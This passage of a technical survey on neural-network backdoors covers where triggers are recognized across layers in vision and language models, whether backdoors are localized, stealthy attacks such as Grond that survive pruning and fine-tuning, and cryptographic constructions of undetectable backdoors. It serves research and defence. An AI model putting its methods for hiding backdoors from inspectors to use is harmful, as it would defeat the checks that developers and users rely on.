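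Zhuang and colleagues suggest that deep layers are critical because they combine simple features into complex ones. Their results are equally consistent with the network detecting a simple feature early and connecting it to the target class late. Early detection is especially likely when the backdoored network starts as a copy of a fully trained clean one, whose early filters already respond to edges, corners and patches of colour.

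### When the signal reaches the [CLS] token

Vision transformers take their output from the [CLS] token, so researchers can directly measure when information about the trigger reaches it. Karayalçin and colleagues did this by comparing their steering results across the 12 layers of ViT-B/16, both for the [CLS] token alone and for all tokens together.

Steering the [CLS] token generally had little effect in early layers, where the average change in the token contained little that later layers could use. The rate at which steering produced the target class then rose sharply over two or three layers, after which the average change alone could often produce the attacker's output.

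For sample-specific noise (SSBA), the rise began at layer 6 on CIFAR-10 and layer 5 on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. Subtracting the direction began to restore correct answers at layer 5 on all three datasets. In these networks, 5% or 10% of the training images contained the trigger. At 1%, the attack was weaker, but both effects still began around layers 5 and 6. The researchers report similar consistency for the other triggers.

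For fixed triggers such as patches and blended pictures, steering all tokens produced the target class even from the earliest layers. A vision transformer turns the pixels of each tile into a vector with a linear function, so adding the average difference at the start is almost the same as putting the trigger into the image. The network can then detect the trigger in the usual way, so this result isn't evidence of early recognition. The method works less well in early layers for triggers that change with the image, because no single vector reproduces them.

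Warping, colour quantization and sample-specific noise reached the [CLS] token in earlier layers than fixed triggers did. Karayalçin and colleagues explain that each tile alone contains enough evidence to detect these subtle changes, while fixed triggers need detectors that depend on position.

Whether a trigger covers the whole image or a single tile could affect the depth at which a network recognizes it. A head that spreads its attention evenly over the 197 positions of ViT-B/16 passes on nearly all of a signal present in every tile, but only 0.5% of a signal present in one. To pass on more of the single-tile signal, the head has to attend more to that tile, which may require earlier layers to mark it first.

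A blended picture also covers every tile, so the trigger's size isn't the whole explanation. But each tile contains a different part of the picture, so the network needs many detectors and must combine their outputs. Repeating the same small patch in every tile would test this. If the signal then reached the [CLS] token as early as it does with warping, the important property would be that every tile contains the same evidence.

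The adversarial search described earlier moved some clean images into the target class, and these images provide a second estimate of the depth at which a network recognizes the trigger. The table shows the average cosine similarity between the change in their [CLS] tokens and the backdoor direction, in networks with the trigger in 10% of their training images.

| Trigger and dataset | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 | Layer 7 |
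|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warping, CIFAR-100 | −0.11 | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Colour quantization, CIFAR-100 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Sample-specific noise, Tiny ImageNet | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Warping, Tiny ImageNet | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.63 | 0.59 |

The match appears at about the same depth as in the steering curves. For colour quantization on CIFAR-10, the similarity rose more slowly, from 0.02 at layer 5 to 0.48 at layer 7 and 0.58 at layer 8. The depth for a given trigger is therefore roughly the same across datasets.

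All of these networks share one architecture and come from one benchmark, so the researchers also trained two other types, DeiT-S and Swin-S, on Tiny ImageNet. They steered the [CLS] token in DeiT-S and the average over all tokens in Swin-S, which has no [CLS] token. Steering worked only in the last few layers for a patch trigger but from around the middle for a warping trigger, the same order as before. The warping networks had trained for 20 epochs and the patch networks for only 5, which may have contributed to the difference.

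### Early formation in language models

Lasnier and colleagues found where the trigger's signal forms in Gaperon models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. They patched activations from runs with the real trigger into runs with a fake one, as in their study of attention heads, but this time one layer and one token position at a time.

The researchers report that the signal forms between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the model. In the 8-billion-parameter model, it settled at the trigger's last token within the first 7.5% to 12.5%, or roughly layers 2 to 4 of 32. In the largest model, it formed in layers 4 to 7. They suggest that the signal may need a fixed number of layers to form, rather than a fixed share of the model. That would make sense if forming the signal takes a few steps, such as joining tokens into words and words into a phrase, that a deeper model doesn't need to repeat. The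 evidence is limited, though, because it comes from three sizes of one model family, all with three-word triggers.

The German trigger in the smallest model is an exception. Its signal first appeared at a token in the middle of the trigger and reached the trigger's last token only around layer 12. A model would need at least 48 layers for layer 12 to fall within its first quarter, and even the much larger 8-billion-parameter model has only 32. The reported range therefore doesn't include this late arrival.

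Kulumba and colleagues estimated that the same 8-billion-parameter model recognizes the French trigger somewhat later, in layers 3 to 7. Their main test replaced the trigger with random noise, while Lasnier and colleagues used fake phrases. The choice of replacement probably explains much of the difference, because using noise greatly understates the effect in early layers.

Even a single study can give two depths for trigger recognition. The attention heads that Lasnier and colleagues call trigger heads are mostly in the upper third of the 8-billion-parameter model, long after the trigger's signal has formed. The researchers ranked these heads by their effect on the next word, so the heads' positions are better evidence of where the model predicts that word than of where it detects the trigger.

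Yu and colleagues trained probes on the last token's activations at every layer in backdoored versions of Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. From layer 1 onwards, the probes distinguished triggered prompts from clean ones with 90% to 100% accuracy for all three backdoors. One trigger came at the start of the prompt and another at a random position, so attention must have carried some trace of them to the last token by layer 1.

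That trace may not be part of the backdoor. An attention head that averages over a 50-token prompt gives each token 2% of the weight, so almost any inserted phrase slightly changes the last token's activation. A flexible probe might detect this change even in a model that had never been poisoned. Running the same probes on the original models would show how much of their accuracy depends on the backdoor.

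The form of the signal also changed with depth. Probes trained at one layer usually worked at neighbouring layers but not at distant ones. In the example that Yu and colleagues plot, probes from different layers became largely interchangeable after layer 17, so the signal stabilized long after the trigger became easy to decode.

Their backdoor vector gives two further estimates of this depth. Adding it to clean prompts worked best in early layers, such as 3 and 5, while subtracting it from triggered prompts worked best around layers 16 and 17. Subtraction probably works better at that depth because later heads can reread the trigger's tokens and replace a signal removed too early. Adding the vector tests whether later layers can use the signal, but the effect of subtracting it also depends on whether the model has finished writing the signal.

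A trigger can be harder to decode in deeper layers. *LLM Forensics* compared how well single features detected the French trigger at two depths in Gaperon-8B. With autoencoders trained on the model's usual data, the best F1 score was 0.95 at layer 15 and 0.30 at layer 26. Adding a feature to clean prompts produced French up to 95% of the time at layer 15, but at most 5% at layer 26. Later layers may represent the choice of French more clearly than the phrase that caused it.

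### Are triggers recognized early?

The trigger can usually be decoded from a network's early layers, but this is little evidence of how the backdoor works, because the trigger is already in the input. Subtle image triggers may be an exception. One detector failed to catch warped images in layers 1 to 6 of ResNet-18, but it measured their distance from the target class instead of looking for the warping itself, so the warping may still be decodable in those layers.

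Information about most of the Gaperon triggers arrives early in the network, but this does not hold for triggers in general. In a vision transformer, sample-specific noise reaches the [CLS] token almost halfway through the layers, and patch triggers reach it later. In the BERT sentence encoder with the trigger "cf", the [CLS] token attended strongly to the trigger only in the last four of 12 layers.

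The difference may come from what the networks learn to do. A model that generates text predicts a word at every position during training, so each position has to collect information from earlier ones. A classifier uses only the final state of its [CLS] token, so a trigger signal that reaches the token in layer 10 may work as well as one that reaches it in layer 3. One test would be to poison a text generator and a [CLS] classifier of the same size with the same trigger phrase.

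In both the convolutional networks and Gaperon-8B, the prediction generally forms in the late layers. A defender who watches only the early layers of such a network may find the trigger there, but it won't yet have changed the prediction.

The evidence for early recognition also comes from triggers that a network can identify from a few tokens. If the trigger were a topic or an event described in different words each time, the network couldn't recognize it until it had processed the text's meaning.

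## Whether localization belongs to backdoors or to the usual attacks

Many of the backdoors described so far depend on a small part of the network, such as a few channels or a single direction. This may be because any backdoor has to work this way, or only because the attacks that researchers usually study do. Many researchers assume that all backdoors are localized. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), for example, treats the concentration of backdoors in a few neurons as an established fact.

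The argument that localization is intrinsic has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The network has to tell triggered inputs from all others.
2. The trigger has to change the output a lot, even if it barely changes the input.
3. The backdoor has to leave clean inputs alone.
4. Some small part of the network must therefore be abnormally sensitive to the trigger.

Zheng and colleagues based their Lipschitz pruning on this reasoning. The opposing view is that the usual attacks make a compact solution easy to learn, because their strong, fixed trigger almost perfectly predicts the target label and the training loss doesn't penalize relying on a few channels. Qi and colleagues showed that at least one kind of structure, latent separability, does depend on the attack, since it weakened when the trigger no longer reliably predicted the label.

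The answer matters for defence because compactness is one assumption defenders might use to tell a trigger from an ordinary feature. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that nobody can tell the two apart without assuming something about the structure of the data or the attack.

### What the premises require

The first premise is true of ordinary backdoors only in a weak sense. The network must treat triggered inputs differently, but no part of it has to respond only to the trigger. If the trigger resembles evidence for the target class, the network can detect it largely with features it already has. Some backdoors need no detector. In a cryptographic construction from *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), for example, the trigger changes the input but leaves the first layer's output almost unchanged.

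Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, compared backdoors with and without a dedicated detector in a model small enough to solve exactly:

$$f(x)=w\cdot x+\frac{\beta}{2}(u\cdot x)^2+c$$

The term $w\cdot x$ is an ordinary linear classifier, and the squared term responds to a single input feature, the direction $u$. The model learns to separate two classes of normally distributed data. The attacker adds a trigger of strength $\alpha$ to a fraction $\rho$ of the examples in one class and relabels them as the other class.

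The model can learn the backdoor even without the squared term, by tilting $w$ slightly. Clean accuracy then changes only in proportion to $\rho^2$, which is negligible when few examples carry the trigger. But the trigger has to be stronger. For a given attack success rate, $\alpha$ must grow as $\rho^{-1/2}$ without the squared term, but only as $\rho^{-1/4}$ with it. If the attacker uses a hundredth as many triggered examples, the trigger has to be 10 times as strong without the squared term and 3.2 times as strong with it.

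A quiet backdoor therefore doesn't require a dedicated detector, but having one makes the backdoor much easier to achieve when triggered examples are rare. The best direction for the detector is the trigger itself, adjusted for how much the data vary in each direction. When Seddik and Seddik trained all the parameters together, $u$ reached 60% to 95% of the greatest possible overlap with the trigger. Their model has only one non-linear neuron, however, so we can't tell from it whether a larger network would use one neuron for this or hundreds.

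The second premise has a similar gap. A small trigger can have a large effect only if the network as a whole responds steeply, but a hundred channels that each add 0.12 to the target class's logit have the same effect as one that adds 12. In *BAN*, Xu and colleagues note that the theory behind Lipschitz pruning concerns the Lipschitz constant of the whole network, and that the relation between that constant and the constants of single channels remains largely unexamined.

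Measurements by Tajalli and colleagues also suggest that backdoor channels are not always abnormally sensitive. In ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the highest Lipschitz limit of any channel was 6.1 without a backdoor, 6.6 with a patch trigger and 6.3 with warping. These differences are smaller than the variation between training runs, which was about 17%. The limit was clearly higher with colour quantization, at 9.4. Lipschitz pruning can still work against the patch and warping backdoors because it compares channels within a layer, not across networks.

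As for the third premise, a detector can be silent without its own gate because the correct class's lead already acts as a threshold. Suppose many channels together produce a signal that averages 6 on triggered inputs and 0 on clean ones, with a standard deviation of 1. If the network adds twice this signal to the target class's logit and the correct class otherwise leads by 8, the target class wins on 97.7% of triggered inputs and 0.003% of clean ones.

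This fails on ambiguous images. If the correct class leads by only 2, the signal's ordinary variation produces the target class on 16% of clean inputs. A ReLU with its own threshold would avoid most of these errors, so forming a gate would lower the training loss. But the signal that the gate detects can still be spread over many channels.

The premises thus require a sensitive network, not a sensitive channel. Whether training usually produces sensitive channels anyway is an empirical question.

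### Backdoors that share neurons with the ordinary task

In the earliest test, a 2018 attack by Liu and colleagues made clean and triggered inputs activate the same small group of neurons. Pruning enough neurons to cut the attack's success rate on spoken digits to 13% lowered clean accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% for the ordinary attack.

Fine-tuning after pruning worked much better. The table gives the attack success rate for both versions of the attack.

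| Task | Ordinary attack: no defence | Fine-tuning | Pruning, then fine-tuning | Shared neurons: no defence | Fine-tuning | Pruning, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100% | 0% | 0% | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Spoken digits | 77% | 43.5% | 2% | 78% | 52% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

Liu and colleagues explain that clean inputs activate the shared neurons, so fine-tuning on clean data can change them. The traffic-sign results fit this explanation, since fine-tuning alone was far more effective against the shared version, but on spoken digits it was slightly less effective. Pruning should have removed only neurons that neither task needed, yet adding it to fine-tuning cut attack success on spoken digits from 52% to zero. Either the backdoor used some of the pruned neurons, or fine-tuning changes the remaining neurons more when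 there are fewer of them.

The attack shows that a backdoor doesn't need neurons of its own, but not that a backdoor can be diffuse, because the shared group was only a small part of the layer. Liu and colleagues also point out that a backdoor could work by suppressing neurons that clean inputs activate, which would leave no newly active neuron to find.

Sharing may also arise without any special training. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) describes a clean-label attack on spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in pulses. In most cases, the attack stayed about as successful after the least active neurons were removed until clean accuracy fell by 4 points. The paper attributes this to the network learning the trigger with neurons that also process ordinary inputs.

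That explanation is plausible, but the pruning test is weak evidence for it. In a ResNet-18 with a blended trigger, removing the least active channels also left attack success at 100%, while two other pruning methods cut it below 1%. The backdoor channels could therefore be removed, even though they were not among the least active.

*ToxScreen* (2026) concluded more broadly that a backdoor in a language model is at least as distributed as general capability. It compared attack success with scores on a general knowledge test after removing 10%, 50% or 90% of various parts of the model. However, three of its five methods removed individual weights at random or by size. If a backdoor depended on only 0.1% of the neurons and had large weights, removing the smallest weights would still damage general knowledge first. Li, Han and colleagues disabled several language-model backdoors by weakening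 a selected set of about 0.1% of the neurons.

### Hidden triggers and prominent channels

In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked whether attacks that hide the trigger from people, or that mix triggered and clean representations, also hide the backdoor in the weights. They tested 12 earlier attacks against 17 defences.

They first used their knowledge of the triggers to measure the trigger-activated change of 512 channels in a late layer of ResNet-18. Some channels changed much more than the rest. For each of ten attacks, removing the channels whose change exceeded some cut-off stopped the backdoor while clean accuracy stayed high. Even attacks designed to be stealthy therefore produced prominent backdoor channels.

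Their own attack, Grond, also restricts the network's parameters during training so that no channel becomes unusually sensitive. Its trigger is an almost invisible pattern that resembles evidence for the target class. The table gives the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 after defences that don't require the trigger. Narcissus is a clean-label attack whose trigger also imitates the target class.

| Attack | No defence | Removing quiet channels | Adversarial pruning | Lipschitz pruning | Reconstructive pruning | Fine-tuning that shrinks large weights |
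|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100% | 72% | 1% | 49% | 14% | 3% |
| Blended pattern | 100% | 100% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 58% | 2% |
| Warping | 99% | 5% | 0.5% | 2% | 3% | 1% |
| Colour quantization | 99.9% | 19% | 3% | 2% | 6% | 1% |
| Blended image, weakened link to the label | 99.7% | 96% | 68% | 99.6% | 2% | 22% |
| Narcissus | 99.6% | 97% | 49% | 98% | 95% | 24% |
| Grond | 98% | 99.7% | 94% | 88% | 85% | 80% |

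Warping and colour quantization, the nearly invisible triggers, were the easiest to remove. This supports the second premise, since a smaller change to the input seems to require a more sensitive response inside the network.

Hiding the backdoor in the features helped the attacks more than the paper's main conclusion suggests. Reconstructive pruning was the only pruning method that stopped the blended-image attack with a weakened link, and it lowered clean accuracy from 93% to 79%. No pruning method reduced Narcissus's success rate below 49%. Someone who knows the trigger could remove the backdoor channels in both attacks, but a defender without the trigger would struggle to find them.

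Grond was the only attack in the table whose success rate stayed at 80% or above against all five defences. When Xu and colleagues used the trigger to find and remove the channels in Grond's backdoored model that responded to it most, clean accuracy fell as well, so the remaining backdoor channels were hard to separate from ordinary ones.

Two comparisons suggest that the restriction on Grond's parameters contributes to this, and that its unusual trigger isn't the whole explanation. The success rate of an earlier attack with the same trigger but no restriction fell to 6% after Lipschitz pruning and 1% after fine-tuning, although other parts of its training may also have differed. On InceptionNeXt, a newer convolutional network, attack success after fine-tuning was 92% with the restriction and 2% when only the restriction was removed. Lipschitz pruning failed on this network with or without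 the restriction.

Xu and colleagues also added the restriction to other attacks. Patch and blended backdoors then survived adversarial pruning much better, which suggests that these triggers can work without prominent channels. The gain was small for warping, colour quantization and a trigger that varies from image to image. The researchers suspect that such slight changes to the input need prominent features to have any effect. If so, localization would be partly intrinsic to backdoors with very subtle triggers.

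The attacker also needs control over training. When the researchers tried to reduce the changes to the weights through the training data alone, their most successful attack worked 91% of the time before Lipschitz pruning and 6% after it. A better attempt might succeed, but this result suggests that training tends to produce prominent channels unless something discourages them.

Labels also made a difference. In a version of Grond that mislabelled its triggered examples, fine-tuning cut attack success to zero when 5% of the training images carried the trigger, but success was still 99% when only 0.5% did. More mislabelled examples may make the network more likely to form a distinct detector.

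Grond also survived fine-tuning in several transformers, with attack success staying near 98% in a ViT-Base trained on CIFAR-10. The researchers didn't measure how concentrated the backdoor was in those networks.

### Quiet in one place, loud in another

In October 2026, Tajalli and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on Grond, published a broader comparison. They measured ten attacks on four image datasets, mainly with ResNet-18 and in part with VGG-16 and a small vision transformer. They looked for traces of each backdoor, which they call footprints, in three places:

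- The input: ten measures of how much the trigger changes the image, from pixel differences to perceived similarity.
- The features: three measures of how far triggered representations differ from clean ones, including the silhouette score.
- The parameters: the Lipschitz limit, the trigger-activated change, and a measure that combines the two.

The table gives each footprint's rank from 0 (smallest) to 1 (largest), averaged over datasets and poisoning rates. The last column gives the attack success rate on CIFAR-10, with the trigger in 5% of training images for attacks that use training data.

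| Attack | Input | Features | Parameters | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 100% |
| Blended image | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 99.8% |
| Warping | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 98.5% |
| Colour quantization | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 99.8% |
| Patches, weakened link | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.52 | 30.1% |
| Blended image, weakened link | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 53.9% |
| Narcissus | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 100% |
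| Grond | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 92.9% |
| Style filter | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 100% |
| Built-in chain, one neuron per layer | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 100% |

No attack had the smallest footprint in all three places. Colour quantization had the smallest footprint in the input but one of the largest in the parameters, while Grond had the smallest in the parameters and an average one in the input.

Rank correlations across the 76 combinations of attack, dataset and poisoning rate show the same pattern. A correlation of 1 means two measures rank the attacks in the same order, and −1 means they rank them in reverse order. The average correlation was 0.66 between input measures, −0.11 between input and feature measures, −0.24 between input and parameter measures, and 0.35 between feature and parameter measures.

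The negative figures are uncertain because each of the ten attacks appears in several combinations, so the effective sample is only the ten attacks. When the researchers allowed for this, the interval for input and parameters ran from −0.41 to 0.07. The evidence is therefore strong that a small footprint in the input doesn't imply a small one in the parameters, but weaker that shrinking one enlarges the other.

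One strong negative relationship did appear between two of the measures, with attacks that changed the pixels less in total scoring higher on the combined parameter measure. Part of this may come from how the parameter measure is calculated, which is by dividing each channel's response to the trigger by its response in a clean network. A larger change to the image usually produces a larger response even in a clean network, and this lowers the score.

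This also affects how to interpret Narcissus and Grond. Their triggers resemble ordinary evidence for a class, so a clean network probably responds strongly to them too. With its trigger in 0.3% of CIFAR-10's training images, Narcissus succeeded 98.9% of the time. It scored 2.1 on the combined measure without restricting the network's parameters, close to Grond's 1.8 and far below the patch's 23.1. Using a trigger that relies on existing features may therefore be another way to avoid prominent backdoor channels.

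Averages can also hide extreme localization. The built-in chain had by far the largest trigger-activated change, yet on CIFAR-10 its combined score was lower than the patch's. The combined score is an average over all the channels in the last convolutional layer. If one channel out of 512 scores 1,000 and the rest score 1, the average is 3. If 100 channels score 20 and the rest score 1, the average is 4.7, so the less concentrated backdoor appears more prominent.

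Small internal footprints tended to come with weaker attacks. Among Grond's successful networks, those with the smallest parameter footprints worked 77% and 93% of the time. There was almost no such trade-off in the input, since colour quantization combined a very small footprint with near-perfect success. This is some evidence that a strong backdoor tends to leave a trace inside the network, although a failed backdoor leaves little trace simply because the network never learned it.

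Grond's result held across 15 training runs with three target classes. Its Lipschitz limit was between 3.4 and 4.6, while the lowest among 28 networks with four other attacks was 6.0. The trigger-activated change in Grond's networks overlapped with that in the others, so Grond's channels don't always respond less to the trigger, even though their limits are lower.

The evidence about parameters comes almost entirely from convolutional networks. Tajalli and colleagues measured parameters for only three attacks in VGG-16. They measured none in the vision transformer because the measures apply to channels.

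### Does a diffuse backdoor still have one direction?

All of these parameter measures apply to one channel at a time, so they can't distinguish a backdoor that has lost its simple structure from one whose structure is spread across many channels.

In the earlier example of 512 independent channels with a standard deviation of 1, the trigger raises one channel by 6, and a cut-off on that channel is right 99.9% of the time. If the same signal is spread evenly, each channel rises by only 0.27. The best cut-off on any single channel is then right just 55% of the time, and removing a channel weakens the signal by 0.2%. But the sum of the channels divided by $\sqrt{512}$ still rises by 6, with a standard deviation of 1, so the trigger is as easy to detect along this direction as it was on the single channel.

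The distances between inputs haven't changed either, so silhouette scores and spectral signatures would give the same results for both arrangements. In this example, the only effect of spreading the backdoor is that it is no longer visible in individual channels.

Some low-dimensional structure is unavoidable near the output. A classifier with ten classes uses only nine independent differences between logits, so the trigger has to move the last representation along one or more of at most nine directions. Ordinary classification needs the same directions, so their existence isn't specific to backdoors, and structure in earlier layers is more informative.

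There are reasons to expect a direction there as well. In Seddik and Seddik's model, training aligns the detector with the trigger. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) cites earlier work arguing that a near-perfectly poisoned network implements its backdoor as an affine map (a linear function plus a constant). In vision transformers, where signals needn't line up with individual coordinates, removing a single direction stopped most backdoors.

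The evidence on Grond is mixed. On CIFAR-10 with 5% of the training images triggered, Tajalli and colleagues measured a silhouette score of 0.44, not far below the patch's 0.51, so the triggered images still formed a fairly distinct group. With 0.5% triggered, plots by Xu and colleagues show the triggered images mixing more with the target class after they added the restriction. Both results come from two-dimensional projections, and neither study tested whether removing a direction stops the attack.

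The number of channels and the number of directions can be measured separately. For each image, let $r_i$ be the change that the trigger causes in a layer's channels, averaged over positions, and let

$$C=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i r_i^{\top},\qquad N_{\text{channels}}=\frac{\big(\sum_k C_{kk}\big)^2}{\sum_k C_{kk}^2},\qquad N_{\text{directions}}=\frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

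Here $C_{kk}$ is the average squared change in channel $k$, and the $\lambda_j$ are the eigenvalues of $C$, which give the average squared change along each of its principal directions. Both numbers are 1 if the trigger always changes the same single channel. If it shifts all 512 channels by the same amount in every image, the number of channels is 512 but the number of directions is 1. The number of directions cannot exceed the number of channels, because the sum of the squared diagonal entries of $C$ is at most the sum of all its squared entries, which equals $\sum_j \lambda_j^2$. Spreading a backdoor over many channels is therefore necessary for spreading it over many directions, but not sufficient.

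An experiment could settle whether the direction survives:

1. Train pairs of networks with the same trigger, data and starting weights, one with Grond's restriction and one without, and keep pairs with similar attack success rates.
2. Compute both numbers at every layer on new images.
3. In a middle layer, remove the principal directions one at a time, starting with the largest. In a separate test, remove channels in order of their response to the trigger.
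4. After each removal, measure attack success, clean accuracy and recall for the target class, and compare the results with those from removing random directions.

If removing one or two directions stops both backdoors with little other damage, while removing channels stops only the unrestricted one, the restriction has hidden the structure without destroying it. If the restricted backdoor keeps working until dozens of directions are removed, then even a low-dimensional signal is a feature of the usual attacks rather than of backdoors in general. The experiment should include triggers that vary from image to image, since a fixed trigger may favour a single direction however the network is trained.

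## What cryptography proves about the limits of inspection

Spreading a backdoor over many channels can hide it from existing tests, but someone may later invent a better test. A cryptographic proof can show that no test a computer could run in a reasonable time will detect the backdoor, including tests nobody has thought of yet. Such proofs assume that some mathematical problem is hard to solve.

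### Undetectability as a game

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, defined undetectability in a way that amounts to a game. An inspector receives either a network $h$ from an honest training procedure or a network $\tilde h$ from an attacker's version of that procedure. The inspector then runs a test $A$, which outputs 1 for "backdoored" and 0 for "honest". The test's advantage is

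$$\Big|\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]-\Pr[A(h)=1]\Big|$$

A test that flags 70% of backdoored networks and 10% of honest ones has an advantage of 0.6, the difference between the two rates. Random guessing has an advantage of 0. A backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test has a negligible advantage. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some power of the security parameter $n$, which the attacker can increase. An advantage is negligible if it shrinks faster than $1/n^k$ for every $k$. The definition therefore describes how the difficulty of detection grows with $n$, not how long a test would take on a network of a given size.

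Black-box undetectability assumes an inspector who can only choose inputs and look at the outputs, while white-box undetectability assumes one who also has the architecture and every weight. Probes and ablation need white-box access, so a backdoor that is white-box undetectable would defeat them too, unless the inspector already had the trigger.

Undetectability is always relative to a particular honest training procedure. It implies that the backdoored network is as accurate as an honestly trained one, because measuring accuracy is an efficient test.

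### Triggers that contain a digital signature

A digital signature scheme has two keys. The owner of the private key can compute a signature for any message, and anyone with the public key can check it. Someone without the private key cannot feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing many valid ones.

Goldwasser and colleagues use a digital signature scheme to put a backdoor in any classifier. The backdoored network checks whether one part of each input is a valid signature for another part. If it is, the network gives the attacker's chosen output. Otherwise, it gives the original network's output. To activate the backdoor, the attacker signs the input and hides the signature in its small details.

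An inspector who found any input on which the two networks differ would have forged a signature. If one signature in $2^{256}$ is valid, an inspector who tried a billion random signatures per second for the age of the universe would have about one chance in $10^{50}$ of finding a valid one. Because the scheme is secure, cleverer strategies don't help much either.

This gate is far more precise than the gates that training is known to produce. Gaperon's French trigger still worked in most word orders, but changing a single bit of a signed message makes its signature invalid. Even someone who has collected many triggered inputs can't make a new one, a property that Goldwasser and colleagues call non-replicability.

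The construction is only black-box undetectable, because the network has to contain the circuit that checks signatures. This circuit runs alongside the original network and controls a switch at the output, much like the separate trigger detector that Gu and colleagues drew in 2017. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide it. An inspector who recognized the circuit in the weights could remove it, but still couldn't produce a triggered input. The researchers also showed that some signature checks fit into a network of only four layers, which might look more natural, but they didn't prove that an inspector would miss it.

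Fine-tuning usually wouldn't remove the circuit, because no ordinary training input has a valid signature to activate it.

### A direction hidden in random features

Goldwasser and colleagues achieved white-box undetectability for a much narrower class of models, which use random Fourier features. These networks have one hidden layer, whose weights are random and stay fixed. Training changes only the output weights $w_i$:

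$$h(x)=\operatorname{sign}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot x+b_i)\big)\right)$$

An honest trainer draws each vector $g_i$ from a normal distribution. The value $g_i\cdot x+b_i$ is measured in turns around a circle, so adding a whole number to it leaves the cosine unchanged, while adding a half reverses the cosine's sign.

The attacker picks a secret vector $\omega$ and draws the $g_i$ so that $g_i\cdot\omega$ is always very close to a whole number plus a half. Adding $\omega$ to an input then reverses the sign of every hidden unit's output, which reverses the network's answer. For example, a hidden unit outputs 0.81 at 0.1 turns. If $g_i\cdot\omega=2.5$, adding $\omega$ moves the unit to 2.6 turns, where it outputs −0.81.

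*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026) illustrates why $\omega$ is hard to find. Honest vectors form a round cloud, whereas the attacker's form thin parallel layers perpendicular to the secret direction $\omega$, a pattern known as "Gaussian pancakes". If $\omega$ changes 100 input values and has length 20, the layers are 0.05 apart in a cloud whose standard deviation is 1. The variance along $\omega$ is almost the same as in every other direction, so methods that look for unusual variance, such as spectral signatures, find nothing. Along a direction only 3 degrees away from $\omega$, the layers blur together completely, so a search gets almost no sign that it is close.

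The theorem covers any data distribution. For a network with $d$ input values and any whole number $c$, the trigger changes at most $d^{1/c}$ of the values and has length $2d^{1/(2c)}$. With 10,000 input values and $c=2$, this gives the 100 changed values and length of 20 in the example. The theorem requires that training leave no input extremely close to the boundary between the two classes, because the sign reversal is only approximate.

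The proof rests on a problem called continuous learning with errors. The solver receives many pairs $(y,z)$, where $y$ is a random vector from a normal distribution. Either every $z$ is a random number between 0 and 1, or

$$z=\gamma\,(y\cdot s)+e \pmod 1$$

for a fixed secret direction $s$, a known number $\gamma$ and a small random error $e$. The task is to tell which. Earlier work had proved that an efficient solution would let a quantum computer find approximately shortest vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe that this is infeasible.

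The link to backdoors is a proof by contradiction. Suppose an inspector had an efficient test for the backdoor. Someone with a set of vectors that were either ordinary or layered could use them as hidden weights, train the output layer as usual and run the test. The result would show which kind they were, solving a problem assumed to be infeasible.

Collins and colleagues built the backdoor with ordinary numerical software, and their statistical tests found no difference from networks without a backdoor. This agrees with the theorem, although failing to find a difference can't prove that the underlying problem is hard.

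The construction shows that, at least in this model class, a backdoor can work without a backdoor unit or a useful backdoor direction in the activations. Every hidden unit takes part equally, so no single unit detects the trigger. The trigger negates each activation vector, so the direction of the change depends on the input, and the average change is minus twice the average clean activation. If the inputs vary enough for the cosines to average out, this average is close to zero, and steering with it would do almost nothing. The only simple structure is in how the hidden weights relate to $\omega$.

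The result has limits. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor hidden in the initial random weights could survive training of all the layers, which is standard in modern networks. The backdoor is also easy to copy, since subtracting an original input from its triggered version reveals $\omega$. The secret gives the attacker little extra power, because, as *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* points out, someone without it can efficiently find changes to the input that work even better.

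### Extensions to other networks

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extended white-box undetectability to networks produced by any training method, as long as the developer obfuscates them afterwards. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but is very hard to understand. A company might obfuscate a network to protect its trade secrets or training data.

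The theorem of Kalavasis and colleagues assumes that indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions exist. Indistinguishability obfuscation makes the obfuscated versions of any two equally large programs with the same behaviour infeasible to tell apart. One-way functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Obfuscation alone isn't enough, because on some inputs a backdoored network behaves differently from one without a backdoor. The one-way function makes those inputs infeasible to find. Unlike the random-feature backdoor, this one is non-replicable. Kalavasis and colleagues extend it to language models by hiding the secret in the wording of the prompt.

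The theorem holds only if honest developers also obfuscate their networks, because otherwise obfuscation would identify the attackers. It therefore has little bearing on ordinary networks, whose weights nobody has deliberately scrambled. It is also purely theoretical, because known methods of indistinguishability obfuscation are far too slow for practical use.

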